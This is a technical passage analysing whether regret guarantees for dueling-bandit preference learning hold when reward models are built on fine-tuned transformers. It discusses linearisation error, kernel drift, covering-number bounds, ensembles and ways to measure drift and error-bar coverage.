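Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, comparing the predictions of RoBERTa-base fine-tuned with LoRA to those of a linearised model. On film-review sentiment, the KL divergence between the two was 0.54, which is larger than the 0.49 between a 95% prediction and a 50% prediction. LoRA alone therefore does not keep training in the kernel regime.

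They then added a penalty (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² for moving away from the pretrained weights, as in the neural dueling algorithm of Verma and colleagues. With λ = 10, the divergence fell to 0.43 and accuracy barely changed. With λ = 50, it fell to 0.32, but accuracy dropped from 91.6% to 89.3%. Their upper bound on the distance between the two models still grows with training time, so training needs to be short even with the penalty.

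Step size also matters. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) updated one layer of Qwen3-4B-Instruct along the gradient of a chosen output. The linear prediction was close to the actual change for steps of length up to 0.01 but inaccurate for very large ones.

The kernel must also stay fixed during training. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* while tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on financial sentiment. The cosine similarity between the current and initial kernel matrices stayed above 0.99, although the matrix changed in overall scale. By their theorem, a cosine of 0.99 still allows training to deviate from the fixed kernel by about 14% of the largest change this kernel could produce.

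### Reinforcement learning and supervised training differ

*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares published language models with their linear approximations. Some of the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning and others with reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers. The table gives the KL divergence between each model's next-token predictions and those of its approximation.

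| Fine-tuned model | Training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Supervised, mixed data | 12.7 |
| Klear-Reasoner-8B-SFT | Supervised, mathematics and code | 17.9 |
| DeepCoder-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, code | 0.125 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.06 |
| Polaris-4B-Preview | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.052 |
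| GT-Qwen3-8B-Base | Reinforcement learning, mathematics | 0.042 |

A reward model learns from labelled examples, as in supervised fine-tuning, but it has a single output and often much less data, so neither group of results is enough to establish how reward models behave. Nguyen and colleagues tested no reward models. They found that the approximation began to break down when they extended reinforcement learning on hard problems from 512 to 2,048 steps.

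Even the smallest divergence in the table, 0.042, would be too large for a regret theorem. Near a tie, a divergence of that size between two predicted win probabilities corresponds to a gap error of about 0.58. The optimistic-challenger proof multiplies gap errors by three, so this would add about 1.7 to the bound on each round's regret, when the maximum possible is 4 for B = 1. Verma and colleagues' theorem requires a width of order T¹⁴ because it needs errors of order 1/T. An error that does not shrink acts like misspecification and adds regret that grows in proportion to T.

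A developer can avoid the linearisation error by training only the linear approximation, as in the variant of NeuralUCB that Zhou and colleagues describe, but this model may fit the preferences less well. When Malladi and colleagues used 64 examples per class, the kernel method scored 89.2% on film-review sentiment, compared with 89.7% for fine-tuning. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, the kernel method scored only 65.5%, compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning.

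### Full fine-tuning: the features move

If full fine-tuning changes the features substantially, the potential lemma no longer limits the learner's uncertainty. Suppose the learner retrains in every round and recomputes the features of all past pairs. In two dimensions, the new weights could map every past pair to (1, 0) and the next pair to (0, 1). If this happened in every round, each new pair would have a squared width of 1/4, and the squared widths would sum to 2,500 over 10,000 rounds. With fixed features, the lemma would limit the sum to 34. Real networks may never behave this badly, but a proof would have to rule it out.

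Retraining also undermines the confidence ellipsoid, because the proof requires the noise in each answer to average zero given the features of the pair. A transformer trained on those answers may have adapted its features to the noise, which would violate this requirement.

One remedy is to retrain rarely and discard the old statistics each time. Suppose each phase uses a fixed transformer, trained only on comparisons from earlier phases, and lasts twice as long as the phase before. The linear bound then applies within each phase, provided the true reward is linear in the features of that phase's transformer. The √T bounds for all phases add up to about 2.4 times the bound for a single run of the same total length. Each phase also needs enough comparisons for its own bound to be informative.

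Starting from a new pretrained transformer, or backbone, also changes the reward class between rounds. The eluder argument needs one class that contains every function the learner might use, and the union of several simple classes can be complex. Suppose there are 1,000 backbones, each with a single feature that is 1 for one response and 0 for all others, with a different response for each backbone. Each backbone's reward class is linear in one feature, but together the classes contain the favourite-response class, whose eluder dimension is 999.

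The covering number grows much more slowly. Combining 1,000 classes of equal size adds only 6.9 to log N, so the bound for a regression oracle would barely change. This holds only if the list of backbones does not depend on the comparisons. If the learner trains the backbone on the comparisons, the combined class must include every backbone that training could produce.

### Counting weights, or bounding their size

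Counting weights gives a log N of roughly P·log T for P trainable parameters. The table shows when √(T·log N), the order of the regression-oracle bound, falls below T. This comparison ignores constants, the number of options and the network's sensitivity to its weights. The parameter count in the second row comes from an experiment by Rahimi Afzal and colleagues. The third row uses Wang, Liu and colleagues' figure for Llama3-8B, where LoRA gradients have about 0.5% as many entries as full gradients.

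| What the developer trains | Parameters | Comparisons until the bound is below T |
|---|---|---|
| Linear head on 4,096 features | 4,096 | 44,000 |
| LoRA on one matrix in each of three RoBERTa-base layers | 37,000 | 480,000 |
| LoRA on Llama3-8B | about 40 million | 820 million |
| All weights of a model with a billion parameters | 1 billion | 24 billion |

An optimistic algorithm would need even more comparisons, because its bound also contains the eluder dimension.

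Norm-based bounds depend mainly on the size of the weights, not their number. The standard argument approximates a matrix by an average of matrices that each have a single nonzero entry. If the absolute values of the original matrix's entries sum to at most b and the inputs have length at most 1, averaging about (b/ε)² such matrices gives a typical error of ε. The logarithm of the covering number is then about (b/ε)² times the logarithm of the number of entries.

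Trauger and Tewari (2023), in *Sequence Length Independent Norm-Based Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, use norm-based covers to remove the dependence on input length, which was logarithmic in the best earlier bound of this kind. *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* (2026) gives bounds for transformers with several layers, limiting either the sums of the matrices' absolute entries or the matrices' ranks. Truong (2024), in *On Generalization Error Bounds for Transformers*, includes rank limits in covers for single-layer transformers.

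The assumption of small norms is hard to meet. If the entries of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix have an average absolute size of 0.02, they sum to about 336,000 in absolute value. For ε = 0.1, (b/ε)² is then about 10¹³, far more than the matrix's 16.8 million entries. Covering only the change from the pretrained matrix gives a smaller cover, but even if the absolute changes summed to only 0.1% of 336,000, (b/ε)² would be about 11 million, so this cover is no better than counting entries. A norm bound becomes useful only for smaller or sparser updates.

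Zhang and colleagues analyze SI-CDB using a cover at scale 1/T, where a norm-based log N grows like T² and makes the bound useless. A proof can use a coarser scale, which leads to the T^(3/4) rate for norm-bounded networks with a regression oracle.

These transformer bounds limit the gap between training and test error on data from a fixed distribution, whereas a dueling bandit chooses its next pair based on past answers. They also do not bound the eluder dimension.

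### Bounded rewards and exact fits

The theorems require rewards between −B and B, but a linear head can output any number. A developer can replace each score s with B·tanh(s/B), which stays within the bounds. However, this makes the reward nonlinear in the features, so the linear proof no longer applies directly, even with a frozen transformer.

B must also be large enough to fit the strongest preferences, because a smaller B would exclude the true reward. If 99.9% of people prefer one response to another, the reward gap is 6.9, so B has to be at least 3.5 and κ is about 1,000 or more.

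An exact maximum-likelihood fit is hard to compute for a network and can be undesirable. A sufficiently flexible network can reproduce every past outcome, including the noise, as long as no pair repeats. Suppose the better response in each pair wins 73% of the time. The true reward then has an average log loss of 0.58, while a network that predicts every observed winner with a gap of 6 has a loss of 0.002. Over 10,000 comparisons, the true reward's total loss is about 5,800 higher. To contain the true reward, the confidence set must have a radius of at least 5,800, and a set that large also contains many poor reward functions.

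Developers often stop training early to limit such overfitting. Inexact training does not by itself exclude the true reward from the confidence set. If the fit's total loss exceeds the minimum by η, the set of radius β around the fit is larger and still contains everything in the set of radius β around the exact minimizer.

Later in the analysis of SI-CDB, training error raises the limit on the total excess loss of the selected functions from 4β to 4β + 2η. An average training error of 0.001 per comparison gives η = 100 after 100,000 comparisons. If the average never shrinks, η grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret bound. For the flexible network above, stopping early could leave η in the thousands. A useful proof would have to treat early stopping as a restriction on the reward class and show that the true reward satisfies it.

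### The search over rewards and responses

SI-CDB also requires searching jointly for the challenger and plausible reward function that together give the highest score. With 16 candidate responses, this could take 16 training runs for every prompt. Each run would maximise one response's score while keeping the total loss on past comparisons within β of the best fit.

An approximate search is acceptable if its error is small. The proof requires the selected score to be at least as high as the score of the best response under the true reward. If the search falls short of the maximum by ξ, the bound on that round's regret rises by ξ. But gradient-based training of a network does not give an upper limit on ξ, so a developer doesn't know how much to add to the bound.

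Restricting the search to 16 sampled responses is easier to justify. The theorem then bounds regret relative to the best of those 16, so the guarantee does not cover better responses that the language model did not generate.

An ensemble replaces the set of all plausible rewards with a few trained networks. The developer might train five reward models with different random heads or different samples of the comparisons, and give each response a bonus based on how much they disagree. This takes much less computation than the full search, but it loses the guarantee of optimism, which in the original proof depends on the true reward being one of the candidates in the search. None of the five networks is the true reward, and all of them may underestimate the best response.

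If each of five networks independently has a 5% chance of being optimistic about the best response, the chance that none is optimistic is 77%. It takes 59 such networks to bring that chance below 5%. Networks that share a pretrained transformer and most of their data tend to make similar mistakes, so the number needed in practice could be much higher. The members of an ensemble may therefore agree strongly only because they make the same mistakes.

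A last-layer bonus uses the linear width formula with the current hidden states as features. With a frozen transformer, the bonus is exactly the error bar from the linear proof. If the transformer keeps training, the bonus covers uncertainty about the head but not about the features.

Two responses may differ only in whether a cited source exists, and the current transformer might give them almost identical hidden states. Their feature difference is then close to zero, and so is the bonus, even though the learner could learn from comparing them. The proof therefore no longer guarantees that the true gap lies within the error bar. If the features keep changing, the potential lemma no longer applies either. The analyses of last-layer exploration add an error term for the learned features, but they bound it only under strong assumptions about the network.

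### Measuring drift from the linearised model

A developer can measure nonlinearity directly on held-out pairs. For each pair, they compare the actual change in the reward gap since the start of training with the change predicted from the gradients at the starting weights.

Automatic differentiation computes this prediction in one pass per response, without storing the gradients. The typical error divided by the typical change is the nonlinear share of what the model has learned. If gaps typically change by 1.5 and the prediction is typically off by 0.15, the share is 10%. Errors of this size add about 0.45 to each round's regret bound.

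The proof requires a bound on the largest error, not the typical error. The developer should therefore repeat the test on the pairs the learner would select, since these often contain unusual responses or overestimated rewards.

Changes in the kernel and the hidden states can help locate the problem. Nguyen and colleagues computed the kernel on 256 examples before and after training and compared the entries. They also measured the angles between the main directions of the hidden states in each layer. Both measures changed little under reinforcement learning and much more under supervised fine-tuning. Large angles in the upper layers of a reward model would suggest that old last-layer statistics are unsafe to reuse.

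### Measuring the kernel spectrum on real pairs

In the linear proof, both factors of √d come from bounding the same log-determinant by d·log T. A developer can instead compute the log-determinant from the spectrum and use its actual value.

Suppose T = 100,000 pairs have feature differences of length 1 in 4,096 dimensions. If the differences are spread evenly across all directions, the log-determinant is about 8,000, and multiplying it by √T gives 2.5 million. If the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i², the log-determinant is only about 380 and the product is about 120,000, which is close to T. So a frozen transformer could have a much better guarantee than its hidden width suggests.

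Rahimi Afzal and colleagues computed kernels from 32 training examples, which took 33 to 245 seconds, compared with up to 46,000 seconds for fine-tuning. The ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, after adding a small constant to both, helped predict which tasks would be easy to learn. But a sample this small cannot show how the log-determinant grows over thousands of comparisons, because a kernel matrix for 32 examples has at most 32 nonzero eigenvalues. The smallest eigenvalue was also almost always close to zero, which is a problem for theorems for neural models that require it to stay above a positive constant.

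Random projections make larger samples practical. Wang, Liu and colleagues compressed each LoRA gradient to at most 8,192 numbers, and at that size the gradients of 144,000 candidate examples took 4.4 gigabytes. The projected and full kernels ranked pairs of examples almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.987. But a correct ranking does not guarantee a correct log-determinant. The projection also limits the kernel to 8,192 nonzero eigenvalues, so the developer should check that the result barely changes when the projection size doubles.

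For a dueling bandit, the calculation should use differences between the gradients of two responses to the same prompt. Gradients of single responses may vary mostly with the prompt, and the variation due to the prompt alone cancels when two responses are compared.

### Checking error bars on held-out gaps

The third measurement tests whether the learner's error bars contain the true reward gaps. Since nobody observes these gaps, the developer has to estimate them from repeated comparisons, preferably by different people. For a pair near a tie, 100 answers give an estimate of the gap with a standard error of about 0.2. Testing 200 pairs this way takes 20,000 judgments, which is expensive with human annotators but feasible with a model as the judge.

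Under the theorems, the error bars are valid for all pairs and all rounds at once with high probability, so nearly every estimated gap should lie within its error bar, after an allowance for sampling error. This check is most useful for the multipliers that developers use in practice, such as the value of 1 in Verma and colleagues' simulations. The theoretical multipliers often produce bars wider than the largest possible gap, which contain the true gap but give no information about its size.

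If a fifth of the gaps lie outside their bars, the developer can increase the multiplier until the bars cover them. This corrects the bars only for pairs like those in the test, so the sample should include new kinds of prompts and the responses that the current model ranks highest, because optimism depends on not underestimating the best response.

Very unequal pairs are hard to check. With a gap of 6, the worse response wins about once in 400 comparisons, so 100 comparisons will usually include no wins for it and give only a lower limit on the gap. A developer can test the error bars reliably only for moderate gaps, which are also the gaps a low-regret learner mostly encounters.
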